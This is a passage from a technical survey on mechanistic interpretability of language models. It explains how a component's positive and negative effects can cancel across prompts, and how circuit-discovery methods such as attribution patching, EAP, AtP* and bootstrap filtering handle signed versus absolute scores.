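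Only zero ablation detects a push that is exactly the same on every prompt. Mean ablation and patching replace the head's output with another output that contains the same push, so the measured effect is zero on every prompt. These methods can detect a push if its strength varies. For example, if a head adds 0.8 to A on some prompts and 0.2 on an equal number of others, mean ablation sets the amount added to 0.5 on all of them, which produces effects of 0.3 in opposite directions.

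Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, had to choose the sign of the metric for a gender-bias task. Given a prompt such as "The nurse said that", the model tends to continue with "she". The metric is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" for professions stereotyped as female, and the reverse for those stereotyped as male. The corrupted prompt replaces the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever leads to the opposite pronoun. They also filtered the dataset to include equal numbers of female- and male-stereotyped professions, which left 986 prompts.

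In this design, the "correct" answer is the stereotyped pronoun. A head that raises the stereotyped pronoun by 0.5 has a mean effect of +0.5. Suppose another head raises "she" by 0.5 after any profession and does nothing after "man" or "woman". Its effect is +0.5 on the nurse prompt and −0.5 on a prompt with a male-stereotyped profession, so its mean effect is zero. The flipped metric therefore suits a study of stereotypes about professions, but it would not detect a general lean towards one pronoun.

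Effects can also cancel when there are more than two options. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions with the letters A to D. They scored each component by its direct contribution to the correct letter's logit minus its average contribution to all four letters' logits, then averaged this score over 128 prompts. A component that always adds 0.5 only to A's logit would score +0.375 when A is correct and −0.125 otherwise. If the four letters are correct equally often, these scores average to zero.

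Splitting the results by correct letter would reveal such a component, and Lieberum and colleagues also reported split results. Those for total effects, which include effects that pass through later components, were confusing and partly inconsistent with their other findings. They suspected that other parts of the model were compensating for the component they had patched.

### Suppression and hedging

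A component can also lower the model's confidence in whatever it is about to predict. This helps when the prediction is wrong and hurts when it is right.

The best-studied example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its behavior with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love", which is already in the prompt. L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. By the paper's measure, this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across ordinary web text.

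L10H7 is also one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. The correct answer to an IOI prompt is a name that appeared earlier, so suppressing copies lowers that name's logit. The same behavior hurts on IOI prompts but helps on average in ordinary text. The head's effects on IOI prompts alone therefore mostly share a sign, but they would cancel in a set that also contained prompts on which the copied word is wrong.

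The size of the gains and losses depends on how confident the model is. Suppose the model gives a token probability p, and a head lowers that token's logit by a small amount δ. The loss rises by about δ(1 − p) if the token is correct and falls by about δp if it is wrong. If tokens like this are correct a fraction q of the time, the average saving is

(1 − q)δp − qδ(1 − p) = δ(p − q)

A calibrated model has p = q, so the average effect is zero. If p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, then over 100 predictions the head raises the loss by 0.02 on each of the 80 correct ones and lowers it by 0.08 on each of the 20 wrong ones. If the model is overconfident and only 70 of the 100 are correct, the head lowers the loss by 0.01 on average. The mean absolute effect is then 0.038, so the cancellation ratio is 0.74. The head lowers the average loss even though it raises the loss on 70% of the predictions.

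Measurements on individual tokens show a similar pattern. McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effects of single heads on web text and found that L10H7 was harmful on almost as many tokens as it was helpful. Half of its total reduction in loss came from 5% of tokens. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 had harmful direct effects on more than 25% of tokens. Two heads, L9H5 and L8H10 (which they class as negative, like L10H7), were harmful on most tokens but beneficial on average. These counts of harmful tokens ignore the size of each effect and include tokens on which a head does almost nothing, so they don't show how much of each head's effect cancels.

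L10H7 increases the entropy of the output, spreading probability over more tokens, and reduces the model's overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues don't conclude that this is why the head forms. Calibration could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

Other components lower confidence without targeting any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. This neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream in directions that barely affect any logit. But the model rescales the stream to a standard size before computing the logits, so a larger vector in those directions shrinks the rest of the stream. This moves all the logits closer together, usually without changing which one is highest.

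Comparing the loss on each token with and without the neuron's above-average activations showed that the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

A neuron like this also lowers the logit difference when the right answer has the higher logit and raises it when the wrong answer does. If it shrinks all logits by 10%, a logit difference of 3.0 falls to 2.7, an effect of −0.3, while one of −1.0 rises to −0.9, an effect of +0.1. GPT-2 small gives the correct name the higher logit on nearly all IOI prompts, so the neuron would usually look harmful there. On a task that the model often gets wrong, its effects could cancel when averaged over prompts.

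In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted multiple-choice answers into four classes by whether they were correct and whether the model's confidence reached 0.5. For each class, they learned a gate between 0 and 1 for every head, with the model's own answer as the target. Because of this target, pooling the classes would have treated support for a wrong answer the same as support for a right one. They then chose heads that either supported confident errors or failed to support confident correct answers. Switching off these heads, typically six to eight, improved calibration on five benchmarks while maintaining accuracy.

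Even a well-targeted change to a model's heads helps on some prompts and hurts on others. In one setting on Gemma3-4B, the method in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) corrected 40.4% of wrong "yes" responses and damaged 6.1% of correct ones. If about 13% of all "yes" responses were wrong, the method would damage as many responses as it corrected, and the net change would be zero.

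### Roles that change with the task

A head can support the right answer in one task and oppose it in another. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for this in heads that respond to the examples in a prompt. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. In the hierarchical tasks, a rule might be that the label is A if the numbers add up to more than 7. In the modular tasks, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number. The metric was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

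The study covered both families in three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. It had three stages:

1. Wang used 192 prompts to shortlist heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels or was especially large.
2. On 200 pairs of prompts with different rules, Wang patched each head's direct path to the output. Heads that clearly moved the readout towards the correct label became "writers", and those that clearly moved it away became "cancellers".
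3. With these roles fixed, Wang zero-ablated the writers, the cancellers and both groups together on 500 new prompts.

In the 410-million-parameter model on the hierarchical task, ablating the eight writers lowered the mean readout by 0.25 nats, so they help on average. Ablating the six cancellers raised it by 0.29 nats, and ablating both groups changed it by 0.00. The effects did not balance in the other five combinations of model and task, where ablating both groups lowered the readout by 0.13 to 0.78 nats. With mean ablation, the readout fell by 0.17 nats even in the balanced case.

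The main result is therefore cancellation between heads, not across prompts. Each group has a mean effect well away from zero, so averaging over prompts does not hide either effect. The effects offset each other only when both groups are ablated together.

Wang took the groups of heads found in the 410-million-parameter model and ablated them on prompts that asked for antonyms or the capitals of countries. The cancellers found on the hierarchical task had opposed the right answer under the number rules, but they supported it on antonyms, where ablating them lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56 nats. On capitals, they still opposed the right answer. The head L11.H4, a canceller in both families of number rules, also helped slightly on antonyms, by 0.07 nats, and had almost no effect on capitals.

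A head can therefore have both positive and negative effects in a dataset that mixes such tasks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the metric also differed between the tasks. For the word tasks, Wang measured only the correct answer's logit, so a group that raised every word's logit would also have appeared to help.

In the other result, from the same model on the modular task, ablating the 11 writers and cancellers together raised the readout on some prompts and lowered it on others. The mean readout fell by 0.14 nats, but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 64.0%, a net gain of 42 correct answers on 500 prompts. The readout must have risen on at least 42 prompts, where the model switched from preferring the wrong label to preferring the right one. Since the mean fell, the readout must have dropped by more in total on other prompts.

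The 1-billion-parameter model showed a larger mismatch on the modular task under mean ablation, where the readout fell by 0.25 nats while accuracy rose from 54.6% to 67.4%. Both models started only slightly better than guessing, so many prompts were probably close enough to the boundary for a small change to flip the answer. Neither figure gives the size of the effects on individual prompts, which a cancellation ratio requires.

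## Where circuit-discovery methods take the absolute value

Many circuit-discovery methods rank components by an "absolute score", which can mean two things. Some average a component's effects over prompts and then take the absolute value, while others take the absolute value of each prompt's effect before averaging. If a component's positive and negative effects cancel, only taking the absolute value before averaging gives it a high score.

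### The order of averaging and taking absolute values

Attribution patching produces a score for each component at each token position of each prompt. Write eᵢₜ for the score on prompt i at position t. To get a single number for a component, a researcher can add over positions, average over N prompts and take absolute values in several orders:

- Average first, then take the absolute value: |(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ eᵢₜ|
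- Add over positions, take the absolute value for each prompt, then average: (1/N) Σᵢ |Σₜ eᵢₜ|
- Take the absolute value at every position, then add and average: (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ |eᵢₜ|

The first formula gives the size of the mean effect and the second gives the mean absolute effect. Each result is at least as large as the one above it, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Here is an invented head with two prompts and two positions:

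| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Prompt 2 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

Averaging first gives 0. Taking the absolute value for each prompt gives 0.4, and taking it at every position gives (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9. If a researcher patches the whole head at all positions together, each prompt has only one effect, so only the first two orders are possible.

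### Signed and absolute scores in pruning

Engineers who prune networks had to choose between signed and absolute effects before circuit researchers did. Molchanov and colleagues measured the importance of each feature map exactly, by removing it and recording the change in training loss. They called this measurement the oracle and ranked feature maps by it in two ways. Oracle-loss uses the signed change, so pruning starts with the feature maps whose removal lowers the loss most. Oracle-abs uses the absolute change, so pruning starts with those whose removal changes the loss least.

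They ranked all 4,224 feature maps of their bird-recognition network and removed them in order without retraining. Accuracy on the training images was higher with oracle-abs than with oracle-loss, which surprised them because oracle-loss first removes feature maps that seem harmful. They attribute this to large changes accumulating and making the network unstable, even if each change lowers the loss on its own.

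Both oracles measure the loss over the whole training set, so oracle-abs drops the sign only after averaging. A feature map that helps on half of the images and hurts equally on the other half scores zero and is among the first to be pruned. The experiment therefore supports keeping feature maps that are harmful on average, but it doesn't test whether to keep those whose effects cancel.

Their gradient-based criterion, which needs less computation, uses the opposite order. It averages over the positions within a feature map, takes the absolute value for each image, and then averages over images. They still judged it by how well it reproduced the oracle-abs ranking. On the bird network, the rank correlation was 0.73 with the scores rescaled within each layer and 0.14 without rescaling.

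Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same kind of criterion to attention heads. They scored each head by the average size of gᵢ, the slope from the earlier argument about training:

I = (1/N) Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because, without it, examples with large positive and large negative contributions nullified each other.

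They tested the score on a translation model and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, starting with the lowest-scoring, without a noticeable drop in performance. They also tried ordering heads by how much performance changed when they removed each head alone, which is a signed measure over a whole dataset. The gradient score gave better results and was faster to compute. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the absolute value, because the gradient score also uses the slope of the loss, while the other ordering uses complete removal and a measure of translation quality or accuracy.

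Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder significantly changed translation quality across the dataset when removed individually, and 4 of those removals improved it. Removing any one of the other 88 made no significant difference, which could mean that the head does very little or that its effects on different sentences offset each other.

### Scoring rules in edge attribution patching

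Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to every edge in the model and keeps the k edges with the highest scores. They define an "absolute attribution score" for a pair of clean and corrupted prompts and say they average it over a set of pairs. They appear to take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, which is also how Kramár and colleagues describe the method. In that case, an edge with strong effects in both directions would rank highly.

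EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, gives each edge a signed score, and a greedy search then selects edges by the absolute value of that score. They don't specify how they combine scores across prompts. But when Nikankin and colleagues ran the EAP-IG implementation on whole samples of prompts, some edges received negative scores. An average of absolute values can't be negative, so the implementation must keep the signs while averaging. Edges whose effects cancel across prompts therefore receive scores near zero before the search begins.

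Hanna and colleagues instead take the absolute value to keep edges that consistently hurt performance. They note that selecting edges by signed score would produce a circuit that performs better but omits parts of the model's behaviour, such as the negative heads in the IOI circuit. Taking the absolute value after averaging is enough to keep those heads, because their mean effects are clearly negative.

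Position-aware EAP, by Haklay and colleagues, scores an edge separately in different parts of the prompt. Prompts can differ in length, so the method first divides each one into labelled spans. In a prompt about how long an event lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span labelled as the subject. The method then computes an edge's score in three steps:

1. Compute a signed score for the edge at each token position.
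2. Add the signed scores within each span.
3. Average these sums over all prompts, keeping their signs.

Separating the spans prevents effects in one part of the prompt from cancelling effects in another, but effects on different prompts can still cancel within a span. If each position in the example above is its own span, the averages are −0.05 and +0.05, although every individual score has an absolute value of at least 0.2.

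### Two definitions in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues use both orders in one paper. Their definition of a component's true contribution c, as mentioned earlier, is the absolute value of its mean effect. But their method, AtP*, is an improved form of attribution patching that estimates c by averaging the absolute values of the estimated effects êᵢ:

ĉ = (1/N) Σᵢ |êᵢ|

They chose this order because imprecise estimates with opposite signs could cancel by accident and hide a component that matters.

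The mismatch is reasonable given how AtP* uses the estimates. It ranks all components, and exact patching then checks them from the top down. If an estimate is too high, the researcher wastes some patches on an unimportant component, but if it is too low, an important one may never be checked. When the individual estimates are accurate, ĉ cannot be smaller than c, so any error from taking the absolute value before averaging leads only to extra checks.

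However, the exact patches are then scored by c. A head with an effect of +0.8 on half of the prompts and −0.8 on the rest would rank near the top under AtP*, but the check would give it a true contribution of zero. To keep such a head, a researcher also has to average the absolute values of the exact effects, which requires no further patches.

The same definition limits the test that Kramár and colleagues offer for components that AtP* may have missed. The test repeatedly patches a random set of components on a random prompt pair. It estimates each component's mean effect by subtracting the average effect of the sets without that component from the average effect of the sets with it. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the mean effects of all the components outside the top of the ranking. A component whose large effects cancel across prompt pairs can satisfy that limit.

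The table summarises how these scores combine prompts.

| Score | Order | Can effects on different prompts cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle-abs | Average, then absolute value | Yes |
| Gradient-based pruning scores | Absolute value per example, then average | No |
| EAP, as described in its paper | Absolute value per prompt pair, then average | No |
| EAP-IG, in the implementation above | Average, then absolute value | Yes |
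| Position-aware EAP | Signed average for each span | Yes |
| AtP*, true contribution | Average, then absolute value | Yes |
| AtP*, estimate | Absolute value per prompt pair, then average | No |

Neither order corrects for dilution, the problem described earlier with head S. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one clean prompt, for example because they responded to a particular name.

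### GradDrop and cancellation between paths

AtP* also contains a repair for cancellation within a single prompt pair, called GradDrop. It is meant for the components described earlier that attribution patching misses because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. GradDrop interrupts the indirect paths one layer at a time:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
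2. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so the estimates leave out every path that runs through it.
3. Compute the estimated effect of every component from this altered gradient.
4. Repeat for each of the model's L layers, giving L estimates for each component.
5. Add the absolute values of these estimates and divide by L − 1. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer removes all of its effects, including the direct one.
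6. Average the results over prompt pairs.

Suppose a head in a 12-layer model has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9 through one later layer, so its true total effect is 0.1. If attribution patching estimates the indirect effect as −1.0, it estimates the total as 0. With GradDrop, dropping the later layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0, while dropping any other layer gives 0. The final score is 1.0 / 11 = 0.09, so the head no longer looks inactive.

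GradDrop needs L backward passes instead of one, although reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the extra computation. It also helps less on a set of prompt pairs than on a single pair, because whether the two paths nearly cancel tends to depend on the pair. A component with a misleadingly low estimate on one pair often has a more accurate estimate on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs but not for sets of them.

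Even with GradDrop, the method still has to take the absolute value of the effect for each prompt pair before averaging. If it averaged signed effects, it would miss components whose effects cancel across prompts.

### Costs of taking the absolute value first

A head with a mean absolute effect of 0.1 could always help, always hurt, or do each half of the time. Nikankin and colleagues observed that building a circuit from the edges with the highest absolute scores can include too many harmful ones. They therefore reserved a share of each circuit for the edges with the highest signed scores and filled the rest by absolute score. For GPT-2 on IOI, this reduced the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's from 0.041 to 0.022 on the validation data, but it increased the distance in three of their six combinations of model and task. Researchers who have saved only mean absolute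 effects cannot make this adjustment.

Taking the absolute value on each prompt before averaging also prevents estimation errors from cancelling. In a signed average, random errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so their average shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If a component has no effect and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean absolute score is about 0.08, whether the researcher uses 100 prompts or 10,000.

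The table gives the expected scores of four invented components on a large set of prompts when all the estimates have errors of this size.

| Component | True effects | Signed mean | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 on every prompt | 0 | 0.08 |
| U | +0.05 on every prompt | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| V | +0.15 on every prompt | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| W | +0.2 on half, −0.2 on half | 0 | 0.20 |

The mean absolute score detects W, which the signed mean misses, but it hardly separates U from T. With 100 prompts, it would be higher for T than for U about one time in seven. The signed mean separates them better, and would be larger in magnitude for T less than one time in a thousand.

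W also moves above V in the ranking, because effects that vary widely get higher absolute scores, even though V helps on every prompt. If the circuit has room for only one of them, including W captures more of the variation between prompts, but including V improves average performance more.

Exact patching removes the problem with T and U because its effects contain no estimation error. Attribution patching has both random and systematic errors. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated with exact effects on Python documentation, the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which suggests that the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. Using more prompts doesn't correct a systematic error like this one, whether the researcher takes the absolute value before or after averaging.

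### Methods that reward agreement

Some methods deliberately favour components whose effects agree across prompts, which is the opposite of what the mean absolute effect does. The filter that Nikankin and colleagues used to remove edges with unstable signs works as follows:

1. From a dataset of N prompts, draw N prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Repeat this to get ten samples, a procedure called bootstrapping.
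2. Compute each edge's signed EAP-IG score on each sample.
3. Take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the edge's ten scores, and form the interval μ ± 1.96σ/√10 (for 95% confidence).
4. Keep the edge only if the whole interval is above a positive threshold or below a negative one.

The standard deviation of the sample scores is about s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the edge's per-prompt effects. If the threshold is zero, an edge survives when the absolute value of its mean exceeds about 0.62s/√N. An edge with the same effects as the earlier head P, +0.8 on 50 prompts and −0.7 on another 50, has a mean of 0.05 and a cutoff of 0.62 × 0.75 / 10 = 0.046, so whether it survives depends on the random samples. An edge with an effect of +0.001 on every prompt always survives, because its scores don't vary. A higher threshold would remove that edge, but also more edges with effects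 like P's.

Drawing more samples also narrows the interval, even though they all come from the same N prompts. This makes the filter more lenient without adding any evidence about the edges.

On the validation data, filtering improved average performance in all six combinations of model and task when the aim was to find the parts that help. When the aim was to match the full model, filtering helped in two combinations and hurt in four. It hurt most for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where the distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues don't report the per-prompt effects of the edges they removed, so we can't tell from these results how many of those edges had large effects in opposite directions.

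Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, make agreement part of the score itself. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs no corrupted prompts. It uses several paraphrases of each prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights:

1. Average the gradients over the paraphrases of each prompt, which leaves one gradient per prompt.
2. Divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer.
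3. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients.
4. Give each head or MLP weight matrix a share according to how much of those directions lies in its weights, adjusted for its number of weights.
5. Multiply this share by the block's consistency factor.

To compute the consistency factor, rescale each prompt's gradient within the block to length 1, call the result uᵢ, and take the length of the average:

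consistency = ‖(1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ‖

The factor is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. In a block with a single weight, each uᵢ would be +1 or −1, so a 75–25 split between the signs would give 0.5, which equals one minus the cancellation ratio for effects of equal size. Gradients in unrelated directions give about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 prompts, which matches the chance baseline for the cancellation ratio.

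Zhang and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as EAP and its variants, or better, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, everything in its top ten belonged to the known circuit.

The consistency factor penalises disagreement less precisely than the bootstrap filter does, because every head in a block receives the same factor. A head with opposite effects on different prompts can still rank highly if the gradients of the block as a whole agree. Its share doesn't fall when its gradients change sign, because the share depends on squares. The averaging in the first step is stricter, because if rewording a prompt reverses a head's gradient, the gradients from the paraphrases cancel before the method computes any score.

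Zhang and colleagues want this to happen because they treat differences between paraphrases as noise and want a circuit for the task that doesn't depend on its wording. The bootstrap filter is justified in a similar way, since a component that helps on every sample of prompts will probably help on new ones, but we can't expect the same of a component whose average effect changes sign between samples. Components whose effects cancel are of little use to someone who wants a small circuit that supports the model's average performance.

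That reasoning is weaker if the signs follow a pattern. Suppose head P helps whenever the giver's name comes first in the sentence and hurts whenever it comes second. Its effect is then predictable on new prompts, and it would easily pass the bootstrap filter on either group alone. On the mixed set, it is only as likely to pass as a head with equally large effects whose signs are random.

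## How often effects cancel across prompts

Kramár and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have measured how much the effects of individual components cancel across prompts. They call this cancellation frequent, but didn't test how many important components it would cause a researcher to miss.

### Cancellation on 120 IOI prompt pairs

Kramár and colleagues used a reduced version of the IOI task with one sentence template and six names. Each clean prompt contains two of the names, and its corrupted version introduces a third. They used all 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered choices of three names. They studied Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

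They treated each attention head's queries, keys, values and output as separate components at every token position. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct name. They computed the cancellation ratio from exact effects and plotted it for each model size, grouping components by the percentile of their total absolute effect. They give the overall result only in words and say that properly measuring its consequences was beyond the paper's scope.

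This design rules out two other sources of cancellation, opposite effects at different positions and errors in gradient estimates, but chance is harder to rule out. The earlier baseline of 0.91 for 120 pairs assumes independent effects, but these pairs contain only 30 different clean prompts, each with four corrupted partners. The baseline would be 1 − 1/√30 = 0.82 if a component's effect depended only on the clean prompt, and about 0.59 if it depended only on which of the six names was correct. Any component whose effect has no consistent direction should therefore have a high ratio, and high ratios matter most among the components with the largest total effects.

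The prompts are also unusually alike. Only the names change, so only the names can reverse the sign of an effect. If a head helps when the correct name comes first in the sentence and hurts when it comes second, its effect would still have the same sign on all 120 pairs, because the template fixes the order. Kramár and colleagues also studied neurons, on prompts that call for "a" or "an", but they report the cancellation ratio only for IOI. They warn that their results may not generalise beyond the few sets of prompts they used.

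### Cancellation across token positions

Two other measurements concern positions within a prompt. They show how much adding signed scores can matter, but not how much effects cancel between prompts.

Haklay and colleagues also compared the top 5% and 10% of edges in GPT-2 small, ranked with and without cancellation between positions. As in the comparison described earlier, the control uses a single method on different subsets of the data.

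| Edges compared | Differ between the two methods | Differ in the control | Rank correlation between methods | Rank correlation in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |

The model has about 32,000 edges, so the top 1% is about 320, and cancellation replaced about 55 of them. These edges may have cancelled only partly, since an edge drops out once its score falls below the cutoff. Haklay and colleagues also tried replacing the sum of absolute scores over positions with the largest absolute score. This changed 17.5% of the top 1%, even though neither method lets opposite signs cancel.

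Makou and colleagues measured cancellation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, predicting D after seeing A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again. The researchers computed an EAP-IG score for each edge at each position and compared the signed sums over positions with the sums of absolute scores. Between 7% and 13% of the total absolute score cancelled, so scores with the minority sign made up about 3.5% to 6.5% of the total.

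Their prompts allowed little cancellation. The clean and corrupted versions were identical until the last five positions, so all earlier scores were zero, and 64% to 74% of the total absolute score was at the final position. They also appear to have combined the prompts before comparing the sums, which would remove any cancellation between prompts from both sums.

Both studies rely on gradient estimates, which can rank components quite differently from exact patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares the two rankings of attention heads using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. On the IOI task in GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, a gradient estimate.

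### Variation between prompts

The spread of a component's effects limits how much they can cancel. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts for two tasks, IOI and completing a year with a later one. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, was often about 0.5.

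This allows an upper limit on the cancellation ratio. The mean absolute effect cannot exceed the square root of the mean square effect, which is √(ē² + s²). Therefore

cancellation ratio ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + CV²)

The table gives this limit for several values of the CV, along with the values expected if the effects are normally distributed.

| CV | Prompts with the minority sign, if normal | Cancellation ratio, if normal | Highest possible ratio |
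|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 42% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

An edge with a CV of 0.5 therefore has effects that mostly share a sign. This need not conflict with the frequent cancellation that Kramár and colleagues describe, because they studied different components with a different metric. A model where most edges have a CV near 0.5 could also have a few hundred edges whose effects nearly cancel. The mean effect of such an edge is close to zero, so its CV is very large, as with the earlier head P, whose CV is 0.75 / 0.05 = 15.

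When Méloux and colleagues estimated the effects with EAP instead, the CV was often above 1. Estimation error therefore makes effects seem to change sign more often than they do, so counting signs from attribution scores will probably overstate how much effects cancel.

They also drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts for each task and found a circuit on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across their models and tasks, and 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI. Cancellation could contribute to this instability, but so could edges with consistent effects near the cutoff.

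Sign changes between samples are more informative. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of edges changed sign among Nikankin and colleagues' ten samples. An edge whose mean effect is two standard errors from zero has only about a one-in-five chance of changing sign among ten samples, so most of the 9.1% probably had means closer to zero than that. With at least 100 prompts per sample, such means imply a CV above 5 and, if effects are normally distributed, a cancellation ratio above 0.75. This much cancellation may therefore be fairly common among edges, at least in gradient estimates, but many of these edges could have negligible effects on every prompt.

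### Counts of helpful and harmful prompts

Counting the prompts on which each component helps and hurts would be more direct. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this systematically for heads, neurons or sparse features (directions in a model's activations that a separately trained network picks out as possible concepts). The token counts by McDougall and colleagues, described earlier, come closest, but they cover only direct effects. Two papers from 2026 contain partial counts.

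In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched groups of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Patching the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. So with the circuit patched, the other 118 heads as a group lowered the logit difference on average. They lowered it on 860 pairs and raised it or made no difference on the other 140. With the circuit intact, the same 118 heads raised it by an average of 1.44.

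Both means are far from zero, so averaging doesn't hide either effect. But the reversal suggests one way signs could change between prompts. Individual heads also reversed. One backup head, L11H2, had a mean effect of −0.36 in the normal model and +0.24 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output. If some prompts leave the name movers inactive, L11H2 might help on those prompts and hurt on others.

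The other count comes from *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), which studies a model that sorts inputs into two classes. Ablating six heads chosen for their influence on correctly identified positives reduced the number of correct positives by 257 and increased the number of correct negatives by 50. The cancellation ratio for these two changes is 1 − 207/307 = 0.33. But each figure is a net change for a whole class, so gains and losses within a class have already offset each other. The counts also omit any example on which the model's confidence changed but its answer didn't.

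### Four influences on the amount of cancellation

Large components are more likely to combine parts that do different things, so their effects can cancel across prompts even when the effects of their parts don't. Suppose one part of a head helps by 0.8 on half of the prompts, another part hurts by 0.8 on the other half, and each does nothing elsewhere. Each part has a cancellation ratio of 0, but the whole head has a ratio of 1. Merging components can also remove cancellation across prompts. If two neurons offset each other on every prompt, their combined effect is always zero and there is nothing left to cancel, even if each neuron's own effect changes sign from prompt to prompt. Nobody appears to have measured the ratio at several levels of detail on the same prompts.

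**Breadth of the prompt set.** Adding templates or tasks gives a component's effect more chances to change sign. The heads described earlier, for instance, oppose the right answer under number rules but support it on antonyms. Researchers have tested how breadth affects circuits. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixes the prompts of two tasks. Researchers have not tested how breadth affects the cancellation ratio.

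**The metric.** Suppose a component always adds 0.3 to the logit of the correct name and 0.5 to that of the wrong name. By the logit difference, its effect is −0.2 on every prompt, so nothing cancels. The log-probability of the correct name also depends on all the other tokens:

- If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.5 and the wrong name 0.1, the component mainly takes probability from other tokens. Removing it lowers the correct name's probability to 0.45, an effect of +0.11.
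- If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.65, the component mainly strengthens the wrong name. Removing it raises the correct name's probability to 0.33, an effect of −0.11.

On an equal mix of these prompts, the effects cancel almost completely when measured by log-probability. Kramár and colleagues used several metrics to check how well their method ranked components, but they report the cancellation ratio for only one.

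**The type of ablation.** *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into its average over prompts and a deviation δᵢ that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, so to first order its effect is

eᵢ ≈ δᵢ · ∂mᵢ/∂a

where mᵢ is the metric on prompt i and a is the head's output. The deviations average to zero over the prompts used to compute the mean. If the gradient is the same on all those prompts, the effects must also average to zero, however large they are. The mean effect can differ from zero only if the gradient varies with the deviation, as it can when the metric is the correct name's logit minus the wrong one's and the correct name changes. Zero ablation adds the contribution of the constant part, which has the same sign on every prompt if the gradient is constant, so it should produce less cancellation in that case.

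The choice of intervention affects which components seem important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by mean effect in two ways, patching corrupted activations into the clean run and clean activations into the corrupted run. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the rank correlation between the two was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. The name mover L9H9 had a mean effect of 0.294 in the clean run and 2.575 in the corrupted run.

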